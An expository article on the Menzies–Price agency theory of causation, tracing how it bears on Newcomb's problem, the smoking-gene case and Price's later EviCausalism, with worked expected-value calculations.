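# The Menzies–Price Agency Theory of Causation and Newcomb's Problem

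## Causes as means to ends, and Newcomb's problem

According to the agency theory of causation, an event A causes an event B just in case bringing about A would be an effective means for a free agent to bring about B. The philosophers Peter Menzies and Huw Price put the theory forward in this form in *Causation as a Secondary Quality* (1993). They began with the usefulness of causes to people with aims, which most philosophers who write about causation treat as a consequence of relations between events, such as regular succession. Their theory needs an account of when one thing is an effective means to another, so it relies on decision theory, the study of which choices are rational. Decision theorists have disagreed for decades about when a means is effective, and their disagreement centres on Newcomb's problem.

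### Newcomb's problem

In Newcomb's problem, a player faces two boxes, a transparent one holding $1,000 and an opaque one. The player may take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing). A predictor who is right about 99% of the time has already forecast the choice. He put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if he expected the player to one-box, and nothing if he expected the player to two-box. Price (2011), in *Causation, Chance and the Rational Significance of Supernatural Evidence*, has God make the offer and Satan the prediction, but the arithmetic is the same for any equally accurate predictor.

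Suppose the player treats each choice as a piece of news about what the opaque box contains. One-boxing is excellent news, since 99% of the time it goes with a full box. Two-boxing is bad news. Weighting each payoff by its probability given the choice yields:

One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

Two boxes: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000

This calculation follows evidential decision theory (EDT), the rule of choosing the act with the highest expected value, where each outcome is weighted by its probability given that one performs the act. Richard Jeffrey worked out the standard version in 1965. With these payoffs, EDT favors one-boxing even if the predictor is much less accurate than this one, as long as it is right more than 50.05% of the time.

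A player who thinks about influence will calculate differently. The predictor has already come and gone, and nothing the player does now can put money into the opaque box or take it out. So the probability that the box is empty, call it α, should be the same in both rows:

One box: (1 − α) × $1,000,000

Two boxes: α × $1,000 + (1 − α) × $1,001,000 = $1,000 + (1 − α) × $1,000,000

Two-boxing is worth exactly $1,000 more than one-boxing, whatever the probability α that the box is full. A player who thinks the box is as likely full as empty compares $500,000 with $501,000, and one who is 99% sure that it is full compares $990,000 with $991,000. This reasoning follows causal decision theory (CDT), the rule of choosing the act with the highest expected value, using weights that reflect only what the act would cause. Its defenders define those weights in several ways, but according to the philosopher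 James Joyce, whom Price quotes, they agree that the weights should express the chooser's judgement of her own power to influence events.

The case for CDT rests on the difference between producing a good result and producing a sign of one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* entry illustrates this with a coin of unknown bias. If the coin lands heads, that is evidence that it will land heads next time, but the first toss does not affect the second. Causal decision theorists see one-boxing in roughly the same way, as evidence that the million is in the box but not a cause of its being there.

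Robert Nozick, who first presented the problem in 1969, described it as a clash between expected value and a principle called dominance. Dominance justifies an act that leaves the agent no worse off, and perhaps better off, however things stand, provided that the choice makes no difference to how things stand. A student might conclude that revising is pointless because, pass or fail, an evening without revision is more pleasant. The proviso rules out this reasoning, because revising affects whether the student passes. In Newcomb's problem the proviso seems to hold, since the contents of the box are already in place. But "makes no difference" seems to be a causal phrase, so a dispute about what counts as a cause could reopen the question of whether dominance applies.

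David Lewis, a prominent two-boxer, called the debate "hopelessly deadlocked" and thought that the two camps relied on different conditionals. One-boxers find it decisive that if they take one box they will be millionaires, while two-boxers find it decisive that if they took only one box, they would be $1,000 poorer than they will be after taking both. Both conditionals can be true, since the first is about what the choice indicates and the second compares the choice with an alternative while holding the contents of the box fixed.

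### The definition of 1993

Menzies and Price credited the idea that causes are means to R. G. Collingwood, Douglas Gasking and G. H. von Wright, and more tentatively to Frank Ramsey, as Price recalls in *Causation, Intervention and Agency* (2014). They added probability to this idea. A cause need not guarantee its effect (many smokers never get lung cancer), so an effective means should be one that makes the end more likely, with certainty as the limiting case.

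Probability alone does not give us a notion of cause. If A makes B more probable, then B also makes A more probable, so comparing probabilities cannot distinguish cause from effect, or either from something that merely accompanies it. Nancy Cartwright concluded from such difficulties that causation does not reduce to statistics, and that we need the notion of causation to tell effective strategies from ineffective ones. But Price argued in *Agency and Probabilistic Causality* (1991) that a probabilistic theory of causation can succeed if it takes the idea of an effective strategy as basic.

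The theory does this using agent probability. The agent probability of B given A, written P_A(B), is the probability of B on the supposition that A comes about from scratch, as the agent's own free act. *Taking Control* (Strandin 2020) illustrates "from scratch" with a doctor's office. Someone who sees a stranger walk in has reason to think the stranger is ill, because people in doctors' offices are less healthy on average than people elsewhere. But someone deciding whether to walk in cannot use the same statistic to conclude that staying out would make it more likely that she is well. Her decision gives the act a new history, which starts with her and does not include the usual route from illness to appointment. On this account, a correlation is causal if it persists when the act has this new history, and spurious if it disappears.

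With agent probabilities in hand, Menzies and Price could say what it is for A to be a means to B: P_A(B) must be greater than P_not-A(B). They did not have to stipulate this, because it follows from the rule of maximising expected value. Take an agent who cares only about whether B happens. Let b be the value to her of B's happening and c the value of its not happening, with b greater than c. Then:

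Expected value of A = b × P_A(B) + c × (1 − P_A(B)) = c + (b − c) × P_A(B)

Expected value of not-A = c + (b − c) × P_not-A(B)

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves (b − c) × (P_A(B) − P_not-A(B)). Since b − c is positive, the agent does better by choosing A exactly when P_A(B) exceeds P_not-A(B). The strength of her desire for B does not affect which choice is better. A definition of causation should have this feature, because whether aspirin relieves headaches should not depend on how much anyone dislikes headaches.

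The derivation requires an agent whose goals depend only on whether B occurs. Menzies and Price described this assumption as a preference for B over its absence whichever act the agent performs, which is too weak. For example, a tablet might raise the chance of relief from 50% to 60% but taste foul. If relief is worth 10 and the taste costs 3, taking the tablet has an expected value of 3 and not taking it has an expected value of 5. The patient should therefore not take the tablet, even though it makes relief more likely and the patient prefers relief with or without it.

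Newcomb's problem has the same feature, because the $1,000 is a side payment. If the predictor is right 50.02% of the time, the box is full in 50.02% of cases of one-boxing and 49.98% of cases of two-boxing. Any player would rather the box were full, whichever choice she makes. Even so, on EDT one-boxing is worth $500,200 and two-boxing $500,800. An agent can therefore accept that A is a means to B and still decline to do A, because its drawbacks outweigh the better chance of B. Price and Liu (2018), in *“Click!” Bait for Causalists*, allow for this by including "other things being equal" in their rough statement of the link between causing and rational choice. The stricter assumption in the derivation has the same purpose, and it means that the definition concerns an idealised agent with a single end.

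### The comparison with colour

The title of the 1993 paper refers to an old distinction between qualities that objects have regardless of observers, such as shape, and secondary qualities, which we define by reference to human responses. Colour is the usual example. On one familiar theory, an object is red if and only if it would look red to a normal observer under standard conditions, so we cannot explain the concept of redness without mentioning this response. On this theory, redness is still real, and objects can be red when no one is present. Sunsets were red before there were eyes, because we apply the standard set by our own eyesight even when we describe a world without observers.

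Menzies and Price proposed that causation is a secondary quality in a wider sense than usual. The usual definition mentions only sensory responses, which they thought reflected philosophers' long-standing habit of treating people as spectators rather than agents. Just as the theory of red refers to how an object would look to a normal observer, their theory of causation refers to what a free agent could achieve by bringing an event about. The comparison also suggested how people could understand "bringing about" without already having the concept of a cause. A child learns what it is to bring something about by reaching for a cup and getting it, just as she learns what looking red is from samples.

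Some readers took Menzies and Price to mean that we notice a special inner feeling when we act and build the idea of causation from it. Price later conceded that the phrase "experience of acting as agents" had invited this misreading. He and Menzies had meant experience in the sense of a school's advertisement for someone with teaching experience, which calls for someone who has taught, not someone who has only watched lessons. The correction also matters for decision theory, because it bases the concept of causation on the agent's practical point of view, that of someone who has yet to choose.

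### Where the two authors parted

Menzies and Price agreed on the comparison between causation and colour and on the inequality between P_A(B) and P_not-A(B), but disagreed about what kind of probability P_A(B) is.

Price thought that evidential probabilities suffice for rational choice. An agent asks how likely B is given that she does A, treating A as her own free act, and then applies EDT without using any causal information. He had defended this position in 1991, arguing that an evidential decision theorist who reasons with agent probabilities can resist the arguments that we need CDT. The position suits the agency theory well, because a theory that defines causes through rational choice would face a circularity problem if rational choice already required beliefs about causes.

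Menzies wanted objective conditional chances, probabilities that belong to the situation itself and not to anyone's evidence about it, and he thought that rational choice requires a causal decision theory (CDT). In his 1984 Stanford dissertation, *Newcomb Decision Problems and Causal Decision Theory*, he had already sided with dominance in Newcomb's problem and counted the problem as a counterexample to Jeffrey's theory, which he otherwise admired. Several philosophers had by then tried to rescue Jeffrey's theory by showing that his rule, properly applied, yields the same prescriptions as CDT. Menzies argued in detail against two of these defences, and in his last chapter he offered a general argument against any attempt to reconcile the theories. If that argument works, it also counts against Price's 1991 defence.

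Agency was also important in Menzies's other work. In 1993 he also published a theory of laws of nature that rests on the different courses of events an agent has within her control when she deliberates. He and Price differed more in temperament than in how much they cared about agency. Price remembers Menzies as "more of a realist, and more of a metaphysician", and describes the wording of their joint paper as partly a compromise. Menzies later moved further from the agency theory. Strandin quotes a 2006 review in which he accepted many of James Woodward's criticisms and gave up the hope of explaining causation in non-causal terms. Woodward defines causation through interventions that need not involve people.

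For most purposes the compromise was harmless. Freely taking an aspirin, for example, raises both the objective chance of headache relief and a well-informed agent's evidential probability of it. In Newcomb's problem, the two kinds of probability differ. Let A be taking only the opaque box, and let B be the million's being inside it. By the 1993 definition, A causes B just in case P_A(B) is greater than P_not-A(B). Suppose first that these are evidential probabilities and that the predictor's record holds for free choices as it does for any others. Then P_A(B) is 99% and P_not-A(B) is 1%, so one-boxing is a means to the million's being there and, by the definition, a cause of something the predictor did earlier. Now suppose that they are objective chances. Once the predictor has left, the chance that the box is full is either 1 or 0, whichever choice the player makes. One-boxing is then not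 a means to the million, and taking both boxes gains the player an extra $1,000.

The requirement that the act be free and from scratch does not settle which of these answers is right. One can argue that a choice with no history gives a predictor nothing to work from, so the correlation should vanish. One can also reply that the story stipulates a predictor who succeeds with free choosers, so removing the correlation changes the story. The definition compares two probabilities, but it does not determine which boxes to take without a decision theory that specifies how to assign those probabilities.

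Menzies and Price both required that an acceptable decision theory agree with CDT's prescriptions in Newcomb problems. This requirement yields two-boxing, but they imposed it on decision theory rather than deriving it from the agency theory. It is also awkward for them, because CDT prescribes two-boxing only to someone who already believes that one-boxing does not cause the million to be there, and their definition of causation was meant to determine whether it does. Price and Liu later asked more generally whether A's causing B makes it rational to do A for the sake of B, as objectivists about causation hold, or whether the rationality comes first, as subjectivists hold. By 2011 Price had given a subjectivist answer and was recommending one-boxing in the most supernatural versions of the problem, because he thought causation itself was strange there.

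## The smoking gene: a correlation that gives no reason to act

Newcomb's problem depends on a highly accurate predictor, but EDT and CDT can also conflict in a medical case without one. *Metatickles and Death in Damascus* (Khan 2023) describes the standard version, in which a gene causes both lung cancer and a fondness for cigarettes, while smoking itself, unlike in reality, does no harm. Smokers get cancer more often than abstainers only because more of them have the gene. A woman who enjoys smoking and does not know whether she has the gene is deciding whether to quit.

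To illustrate her problem with invented figures, suppose that 20% of people carry the gene, and that 80% of carriers smoke, compared with 20% of non-carriers. Whether or not they smoke, 50% of carriers and 5% of non-carriers get cancer. Out of 1,000 people, 160 carriers and 160 non-carriers smoke, so half of all smokers have the gene. Of the 680 non-smokers, only 40 have it, or about 5.9%. The cancer rate is therefore 27.5% among smokers and about 7.6% among non-smokers.

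Suppose smoking is worth 1 to her and cancer −10. If she takes the observed rates as her own probabilities, abstaining has the higher expected value. If she uses agent probabilities, her risk of cancer is 14% either way, so smoking has the higher expected value.

| | Smoke | Abstain |
|---|---|---|
| Observed cancer rate | 27.5% | 7.6% |
| Expected value at that rate | −1.75 | −0.76 |
| Agent probability of cancer | 14% | 14% |
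| Expected value at that probability | −0.40 | −1.40 |

Most people find this case easier than Newcomb's. Abstaining would deprive the woman of a pleasure without changing her risk. David Lewis called this kind of abstinence an ostrich's "useless policy of managing the news", and objected that EDT seems to recommend it. Whether EDT does recommend it depends on which probabilities she is entitled to use.

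### Why a free act has no bearing on the gene

The 14% figure is the cancer rate in the whole population, where 20% of people have a 50% risk and 80% have a 5% risk. It applies to both options because we suppose that she decides freely, which gives the act a new history, as it did for the person deciding whether to walk into the doctor's office. Carriers and non-carriers can both decide freely, so her decision leaves the probability that she is a carrier at 20%.

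A real causal influence still changes the agent probabilities under the same supposition. If smoking added 10 percentage points to everyone's risk, the observed rates would be 37.5% for smokers and 7.6% for nonsmokers, a difference of about 30 points. The agent probabilities would be 24% for smoking and 14% for not smoking, and the 10-point difference is exactly the risk that smoking adds.

Spurious correlations like the one in the original story had long troubled philosophers who define a cause as something that makes its effect more probable. They usually try to rule these correlations out by appealing to screening off. In the story, 50% of carriers and 5% of non-carriers get cancer, whether or not they smoke. The gene screens off smoking from cancer because, once we know whether someone has it, knowing whether they smoke doesn't help predict cancer. But a third fact can screen off a causal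 correlation too. In real life, tar in the lungs might screen off smoking from cancer, and tar is part of how smoking causes cancer. To count the gene and ignore the tar, we must already know which facts are causes of smoking and which are its effects.

In his 1991 paper, Price offers a way out of this circle. Nobody has to list the facts to hold fixed, because supposing that the act is free removes the influence of whatever led to it, known or unknown, and leaves its consequences in place. But Price had to justify this supposition without mentioning causes. His agents choose without causal information, so he could not say that the woman should ignore the correlation because smoking does not affect her genes.

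### The tickle defence

One such reason is that she already has better evidence than her own act. Suppose that the gene leads people to smoke only by giving them an urge (the "tickle"), and that she notices the urge in herself. She can conclude before acting that she resembles the smokers in the population and that her risk is about 27.5%. Whether she then smokes gives her no further evidence. Her risk is higher than 14%, but it is the same whether or not she smokes, so it gives her no reason to forgo the pleasure of smoking.

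Ellery Eells generalised the defence in the early 1980s. A gene might work without any distinctive urge, but Eells argued that it can influence a rational person's choice only through her beliefs and desires, since these are what decision theory takes choices to depend on. Let T be a complete description of them. In Khan's presentation the argument starts from this equation:

P(smoke | T and gene) = P(smoke | T and no gene)

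Probabilistic independence runs in both directions, so it follows that:

P(gene | T and smoke) = P(gene | T and abstain)

An agent who knows T can therefore follow EDT and smoke. Eells also had to assume that the gene does not change how people reason from their beliefs and desires, for instance by making carriers bad at applying EDT.

Lewis accepted that a fully rational, self-aware agent would never face a Newcomb problem if Eells was right. But he thought decision theory should also advise people who are only partly rational. Their choices may depend on something besides their beliefs and desires, or they may be unable to tell how strong their desires are until they act. Paul Horwich replied that someone who does not know her own beliefs and desires cannot apply EDT, which requires her to calculate with them. Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, makes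 a similar point and adds that CDT is no easier for an imperfect agent to apply, because she has to weigh every relevant causal hypothesis. The reply works well for agents who cannot tell how strong their desires are. It is less effective for agents whose choices depend on something besides their beliefs and desires, because a woman might know exactly what she wants and still suspect that she will smoke regardless.

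Even an ideal agent has to acquire her self-knowledge, and Brian Skyrms showed that the process can keep her from two-boxing. He modelled deliberation in Newcomb's problem as gradual. The agent starts with some probability that she will take both boxes, raises it while two-boxing has the higher expected value, and lowers it while one-boxing does. He also assumed that the evidential gap between the acts closes as she becomes certain what she will do. An undecided agent sees a wide gap and moves towards one-boxing, which narrows the gap until the two acts have equal expected value. She then stops, almost resolved to take one box. Unless she began close to certain that she would take both boxes, she never reaches the decision to two-box that Eells promised.

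Huttegger objects that this agent stops deliberating too soon. Her act still carries information about the box, so further reflection might be worthwhile even though the two options look equally good for now. In his model, her act carries less and less of this information as she deliberates, whichever way she is leaning. She may lean more towards one-boxing at first, but once the act carries little enough information, she reverses and ends up certain that she will take both boxes.

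The smoker would switch to smoking fairly early. Each percentage point of extra cancer risk lowers her expected utility by 0.1, and smoking raises it by 1, so she should smoke as soon as the gap between her two conditional probabilities of cancer falls below 10 points. The gap starts at nearly 20 points, so self-knowledge has to remove only about half of it. For the agency theory of causation, self-knowledge has to remove the whole gap, because the theory counts any gap as causal. An agent left with a gap of one point would be right to smoke, but would also have to conclude that smoking causes cancer.

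According to Huttegger, the gap closes for an agent who acts with what he calls integrity, meaning that her choice depends only on her beliefs, her desires and a decision rule she accepts. It may not close completely if she believes that hidden factors influence her, or that a predictor understands her decisions better than she does.

Closing the gap does not always make EDT and CDT agree, either. Khan applies Huttegger's model to a problem called Death in Damascus, in which Death, a reliable predictor, has an appointment with Tereza tomorrow in either Damascus or Aleppo. She can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo. Survival is worth 10, and fleeing lowers her payoff by 1. Whichever she chooses, she has reason to wish she had chosen the other. Under a causal theory of Joyce's, with a predictor who is right 99% of the time, she flees with a probability of 0.474. Khan supposes that Tereza's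 two probabilities for Death's being in Aleppo, 1% if she stays and 99% if she flees, both become 50%. Staying is then worth 5 and fleeing 4, so the evidentialist simply stays. In the smoking gene problem, the choice doesn't depend on where the two probabilities meet, because smoking is better by 1 at any shared value.

### Price's argument from motives

In *Against causal decision theory* (1986), Price defended EDT with the principle of total evidence, which requires us to base probability judgements on all the relevant evidence we have. His defence relies on the agent's reason for abstaining, which is evidence she has even if she cannot detect the urge.

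Price's 1991 version concerns Coco, a chocolate lover who suffers from migraine. A pre-migrainous state causes people both to eat chocolate and, later, to have the headache. Coco's only motive for declining chocolate would be to avoid a sign of the coming migraine. That motive is enough to explain the abstinence without supposing that the pre-migrainous state is absent. Coco would belong to an unusual class of abstainers, and Price thought that Coco had no way to estimate how many of them are about to have a migraine. Without that probability, Coco should leave the migraine out of the decision and eat the chocolate.

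The same reasoning applies to the smoker. Most abstainers in the population do not much like cigarettes, and their low cancer rate reflects this. She does like them, and would be abstaining because she had read the statistics. If everyone gave up smoking because of the statistics, carriers and non-carriers would abstain alike, and 14% of abstainers would get cancer. The observed rate of 7.6% comes from people who abstained for other reasons.

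One could stipulate that the correlation holds whatever a person's reasons are. Price answered that Coco cannot accept this and still treat the choice as a genuine decision, because a deliberating agent has to assume that what she does will depend on her beliefs and desires.

In *Egan and Agents*, Daniel Dohrn accepts the point about unusual abstainers but thinks Price infers too much from it. If Coco eats the chocolate, it is probably because the pre-migrainous state has made it attractive, as it does for other people. So the probability of migraine given eating is known, and only the probability given abstaining is missing. The tickle defence can help supply it, since someone who wants the chocolate has the same evidence of the state whether she eats it or not. For the smoker, that would put both probabilities at 27.5%.

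Dohrn's second objection uses a case from Andy Egan. Paul would like a world without psychopaths and can press a button that kills them all. He is confident that only a psychopath would press it, and he very much wants to live. EDT advises against pressing, and so do most of the philosophers Dohrn asked informally. But Price's argument seems to remove the link between pressing and being a psychopath, just as it removed the link between chocolate and migraine. If so, Paul may as well press.

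The agency theory still gives the right causal verdict, because pressing raises Paul's probability of death from roughly zero. But his choice depends on how much it rises. If a free act has no bearing on what sort of person Paul already is, the risk is only as large as his prior suspicion that he is a psychopath. The objection therefore counts against agent probabilities as a guide to choice more than as a test for causes.

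Dohrn's own remedy keeps EDT but adjusts the agent's probabilities for the decision. If a feature is causally independent of her act, she should assign it the same probability under every option. Suppose Coco thinks the pre-migrainous state is 90% likely if she eats chocolate and 20% likely if she abstains. Averaging these gives 55% for both options. If a migraine has utility −100 and chocolate has utility 1, eating has an expected utility of −54 and abstaining −55. An evidentialist who already has causal beliefs could adopt this rule, but Price could not, because the agent would have to identify causal independence before choosing.

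### Ramsey's ultimate contingency

Frank Ramsey had proposed a broader principle in 1929. He described one's own present action as an "ultimate contingency", and held that any present volition of ours is "(for us) irrelevant to any past event". Other people can treat it as a sign of the past, and so can we later. The smoker has had her genes since conception, so on Ramsey's view her choice is irrelevant to them, for her, while she is making it. Her probability of cancer is then 14% whether or not she smokes. Her doctor, seeing her smoke, may still reasonably suspect that she has the gene.

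This gives the agency theory the exact equality it needs without requiring introspection, but it is a stronger claim than the evidence from deliberation supports. Ramsey made no exceptions, whereas Huttegger makes acts irrelevant to the past only for agents who act with integrity. A woman who suspects that a hidden compulsion guides her may find it hard to believe that her next cigarette is not evidence of anything.

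Ramsey's principle also treats the past and the future differently. It would be circular for Price to explain this difference by saying that acts cannot affect the past, because he took the practical standpoint of agents as basic and used it to explain the direction of causation. In *Can We Reduce Causal Direction to Probabilities?*, David Papineau reverses the explanation. He starts from the "fork asymmetry", a statistical difference between the two directions of time. Two effects of a common cause tend to occur together, as smoking and cancer do in the story, but two independent causes of a common effect usually do not. He uses this pattern to explain both causation and agency, with facts about agents explained last.

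Papineau has since become more doubtful about probabilistic theories in general. In *Causal inference and the metaphysics of causation* (2025), he argues that they do not adequately explain why researchers succeed in inferring causes from statistics. If he is right, a theory of causation has to account for that success as well as the outlook of someone deciding what to do.

### Does deliberation crowd out prediction?

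Ramsey also wrote that an agent's present act is not "an intellectual problem" for her, because she can make it happen or not. Isaac Levi later expressed a related idea with the slogan that deliberation crowds out prediction. In its strong form, the claim is that someone choosing between options cannot assign a probability to her taking any of them.

Liu and Price (2019), in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*, explain why the claim holds in Ramsey's own theory, which measures degrees of belief by the bets a person will accept. If someone offers the smoker $100 if she smokes this evening, she has no reason to ask how likely she is to smoke, because the offer is just another reason to smoke. Her answer will show what she wants, but not how probable she thought smoking was. The restriction covers only present choices. She can still bet on whether she will be smoking next year,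 and Ramsey allowed that people can try to predict their own future acts.

Rabinowicz, in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out SELF-Prediction?*, accepts the argument about bets but concludes that if offering a bet changes how likely the act is, betting is just a poor way to measure that probability. The probability may still exist. The smoker might have thought yesterday that she had an 80% chance of smoking today, and starting to deliberate gives her no new evidence against that estimate. The estimate could even be useful, since there is little point in spending an hour considering an option she is very unlikely to take. Hajek (2016), in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, also rejects the thesis. Levi, in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, replied to Rabinowicz that nobody can coherently deliberate about an act and predict it at the same time.

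Some of this dispute concerns the meaning of "prediction". *Prediction and Decision* (2026) describes a volunteer whose thoughts neuroscientists control through a chip in the brain. When they announce that they will send the volunteer for a walk at lunchtime, the volunteer believes them and predicts a walk. A person who decides to take a walk also has a view of what she will do, but she bases it on her reasons for acting, whereas the volunteer relies on evidence. Liu and Price think that many apparent disagreements are about whether to call an intention a kind of belief.

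For the smoking gene, it matters less whether she has a probability of smoking than what follows if she does not. Rabinowicz points out that three other probabilities can determine it. With A for smoking and B for cancer:

P(A) = [P(B) − P(B | not-A)] / [P(B | A) − P(B | not-A)]

The population's cancer rates are 14% overall, 27.5% for smokers and 7.65% for abstainers, which implies that (14 − 7.65) / (27.5 − 7.65), or 32%, of people smoke. If deliberation leaves her with no probability of smoking, she cannot adopt all three figures as her own probabilities, because together they would imply a 32% probability that she smokes. The crowding-out thesis does not determine which figures she should give up. She could keep 14% as her risk of cancer, in which case both her conditional probabilities must also be 14%, as the agency theory requires. But she could instead keep the observed rates for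 smokers and abstainers and have no overall estimate of her risk. EDT uses only the conditional probabilities, so under EDT she should still abstain.

Joyce rejects Levi's thesis but defends a weaker one, the Evidential Autonomy Thesis (2007), on which a rational agent may ignore any evidence about what she is likely to do while she is deliberating. Liu and Price argue that this is effectively Levi's thesis. Joyce's thesis would let the smoker disregard a family history that makes her likely to smoke, but it would not obviously let her disregard what choosing to smoke would indicate about her genes. Joyce continued to regard Newcomb problems as counterexamples to EDT.

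Christopher Hitchcock has suggested that free action may be a useful fiction. A smoker could then reason as if her choice had no causal history, while believing that it has one. This makes the supposition easier to accept, but Price would still have to explain why the fiction is useful. The natural explanation is that it stops people from acting on correlations they cannot exploit, but that explanation relies on the distinction between influence and mere correlation that his theory was meant to explain.

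## Newcomb's boxes and a fair coin: Price's argument for taking one box

In the smoking case, Price could defend EDT and still let the woman smoke, as CDT does. Newcomb's problem is harder for him, because a good enough predictor might foresee even the player's free choices. In his paper on supernatural evidence (final version 2012), Price approached the problem through a game about chance.

God offers a free bet on a fair coin. A correct bet on Heads pays $100, a correct bet on Tails pays $50, and a wrong bet costs nothing. At even chances, betting on Heads is worth $50 and betting on Tails $25. Satan, who can see the future and is telling the truth, agrees that the coin is fair but adds that it lands Tails about 99% of the time when this player bets. At that rate, betting on Heads is worth $1 and betting on Tails $49.50.

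David Lewis's work on chance seems to support betting on Tails. According to his Principal Principle, a rational person's degree of belief in an event equals its known objective chance, unless she has inadmissible evidence, which is direct information about how a chance process will turn out, such as a reliable crystal ball would give. Someone who knows only that a coin is fair should be 50% confident of heads. Lewis thought it an "obvious blunder" to apply the same figure to someone who also knows that 99 of the next 100 tosses will land heads. By the same reasoning, a player who trusts Satan should bet on Tails.

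### The option of not betting

Price then lets the player decline to bet. She has no reason to refuse a free bet, but Satan's information now gives her only the conditional probability that the coin will land Tails, which is almost certain if she bets and 50% if she does not. Lewis's version of CDT weights outcomes by the player's unconditional beliefs about matters she cannot influence. He insisted on unconditional beliefs because using probabilities conditional on the act would turn his theory back into EDT. Price argues that the only unconditional probability of Heads available to her is 50%, which makes Heads the better bet.

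This leaves Lewis with three unattractive answers. If he recommends Heads whether or not she may decline, he ignores inadmissible evidence. If he always recommends Tails, he relies on the conditional probabilities that his theory excludes. And if he recommends Tails when she has to bet but Heads when she may decline, her choice between two bets depends on whether she could also have turned down a gift.

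The 50% figure is open to question. A player who is sure that she will accept a free bet should give Tails an unconditional probability of about 99%. More generally, if a player's probability of betting is q, her probability of Heads is 0.01q + 0.5(1 − q). Tails is the better bet when this is below one third, which happens when q is above about 34%. A causalist who lets deliberating agents predict their own acts can therefore recommend Tails in both games. Price thinks that deliberation rules out such predictions, so this part of his argument depends on a thesis that Rabinowicz, Hájek and Joyce all reject.

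Lewis had noticed cases of this kind and said that he had "no firm views" about them. In a 1982 letter to Rabinowicz, he described a knight who could greatly improve his chances in battle by spending everything he has on armour. The knight then learns from trustworthy news from the future that he will survive, but not whether he bought the armour. Lewis saw "excellent reasons both ways". Price replies that if a theory gives no answer in these extraordinary cases, we have little reason to trust it in Newcomb's problem, which is just as extraordinary.

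He also turns the coin game into a close version of Newcomb's problem. The player can take only an opaque box, which will be opened tomorrow, or take both that box and a visible $1,000. The opaque box will hold $1,000,000 if a fair coin lands Tails at midnight and nothing if it lands Heads. Satan reports that the coin lands Tails for 99% of the people who take one box and Heads for 99% of those who take both. The payoffs and probabilities match those in Newcomb's problem, but the coin toss that settles the contents happens after the player chooses.

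A causalist might accept Price's verdict on the simple coin game and still take both boxes here. Someone who bets on Tails and wins $50 has no cause for regret, because she would have won nothing by betting on Heads. But a causalist will say that someone who takes one box and finds the million would have had another $1,000 if she had taken both.

### From strange chances to strange causes

To answer this, Price draws on Ned Hall, who proposed that no evidence is inadmissible. Hall compares chance to an expert who is extremely good at judging what any piece of evidence supports. On this view, the chance of an event cannot differ from the degree of belief that is reasonable given all the evidence. If Satan is trustworthy, the chance of Tails, given what he has told the player, is not 50%, however ordinary the coin looks. Hall and Lewis recommend the same degrees of belief but differ over whether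 to describe the case as one of strange chances or as an exception to the Principal Principle.

Price argues similarly about causation. On Hall's view, the chance of Tails in the boxed version of the game is 99% given one-boxing and 1% given two-boxing. The player decides whether to take one box or two, so she raises the chance of Tails by one-boxing. If causing something is, roughly, raising its chance, then her choice causes the coin to land Tails.

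Price generalises this into a view he calls EviCausalism, which defines causal dependence as whatever an ideal agent, when deliberating, would treat as evidential dependence of outcomes on acts. More exactly, B depends causally on A if and only if an expert agent who cares about B would take P(B | A) to differ from P(B) when calculating the evidential expected value of bringing about A.

This is close to the 1993 definition, with an expert in place of an ordinary agent. But the comparison with P(B) is less convenient, because an agent who also has P(B) can use Rabinowicz's formula to predict her own act, which Price thinks she cannot do while she deliberates. The 1993 definition avoids this problem by comparing P_A(B) with P_not-A(B), and it gives the same verdicts.

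In the original Newcomb problem, EviCausalism and the 1993 definition, read with evidential probabilities, both imply that the choice causally affects the earlier prediction if the predictor's record holds for free choices. CDT must then use the same weights as EDT, so it also recommends taking one box. By Joyce's definition, the player in a Newcomb problem must believe that her act does not affect the prediction. Price regards this as a point about terminology, since the player still has to choose.

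EviCausalism thus meets the 1993 demand that decision theory agree with CDT. Menzies and Price had expected this agreement to mean two-boxing, but Price now defends one-boxing and keeps the agreement by changing CDT's account of causes. The coin version also narrows his old disagreement with Menzies over the kind of probability involved. If Hall is right about chance, even someone who insists on objective chances, as Menzies did, has to accept that one-boxing makes Tails more likely.

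Price does not require anyone to use the word "causation" in this way. A causalist may keep the ordinary notion, on which the choice does not affect the box, but only if she admits exceptions to CDT, as Lewis admitted exceptions to the Principal Principle. Price thinks the rational choice is one box on either usage, and he and Liu later developed this point into a dilemma using Michael Dummett's work on backward causation.

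To argue against that combination, Price borrows a challenge from Lewis, who told rival theorists of chance not to call anything "chance" unless they could show how knowledge of it should constrain belief. Price likewise asks causalists to show why causal facts, as they understand them, should constrain deliberation. EviCausalists can answer easily because they define causal facts by their role in deliberation, but that does not show that their definition picks out what other people mean by "cause".

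### Assigning people by lot

EviCausalism would be absurd if it implied that a woman could get rid of the smoking gene by not smoking. To distinguish such cases from Newcomb's problem, Price imagines a lottery that assigns people to one choice or the other, and asks whether those assigned the "evidential" choice would still do better on average.

In the smoking example, both groups would have the same cancer rate, and the people assigned to abstain would have given up a pleasure for nothing. A realistic predictor, who relies on people's personalities or past behaviour, could not foresee the result of a lottery. If he filled the same share of boxes in each group, the two-boxers would average $1,000 more. Price agrees with ordinary CDT in both cases. But if the predictor is a seer who foresees the choice however it is made, the one-boxers would still be far richer on average, and Price recommends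 taking one box.

Most people who face such a choice have not drawn lots, so Price has to explain why they should reason as if they had. He argues that an agent cannot regard her act as correlated with anything she could find out before deciding. If she could learn that she had the gene, for example, she could then choose in a way that breaks the supposed correlation. A correlation with something she cannot find out, such as the contents of a closed box, may survive this argument, and Price says that any correlation that does is causal by his definition.

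The lottery also clarifies the 1993 phrase "from scratch". Supposing that a choice has no history breaks its link with a realistic predictor's prediction but not with a seer's, because a seer relies on the choice itself rather than on what led to it. The seer's prediction is like the tar in a smoker's lungs, which is there however the person came to smoke.

But Price and the causalist may not disagree about the seer. Bourne and Caddick Bourne (2024) observe in *The Absurdity of Rational Choice* that if the predictor has something like perceptual access to the future choice, the player can cause the box to be full by taking only that box. Ordinary CDT then recommends one-boxing too. EviCausalism adds the stronger claim that a correlation which survives free choice is enough for causation, even if nothing carries an influence from the choice to the box.

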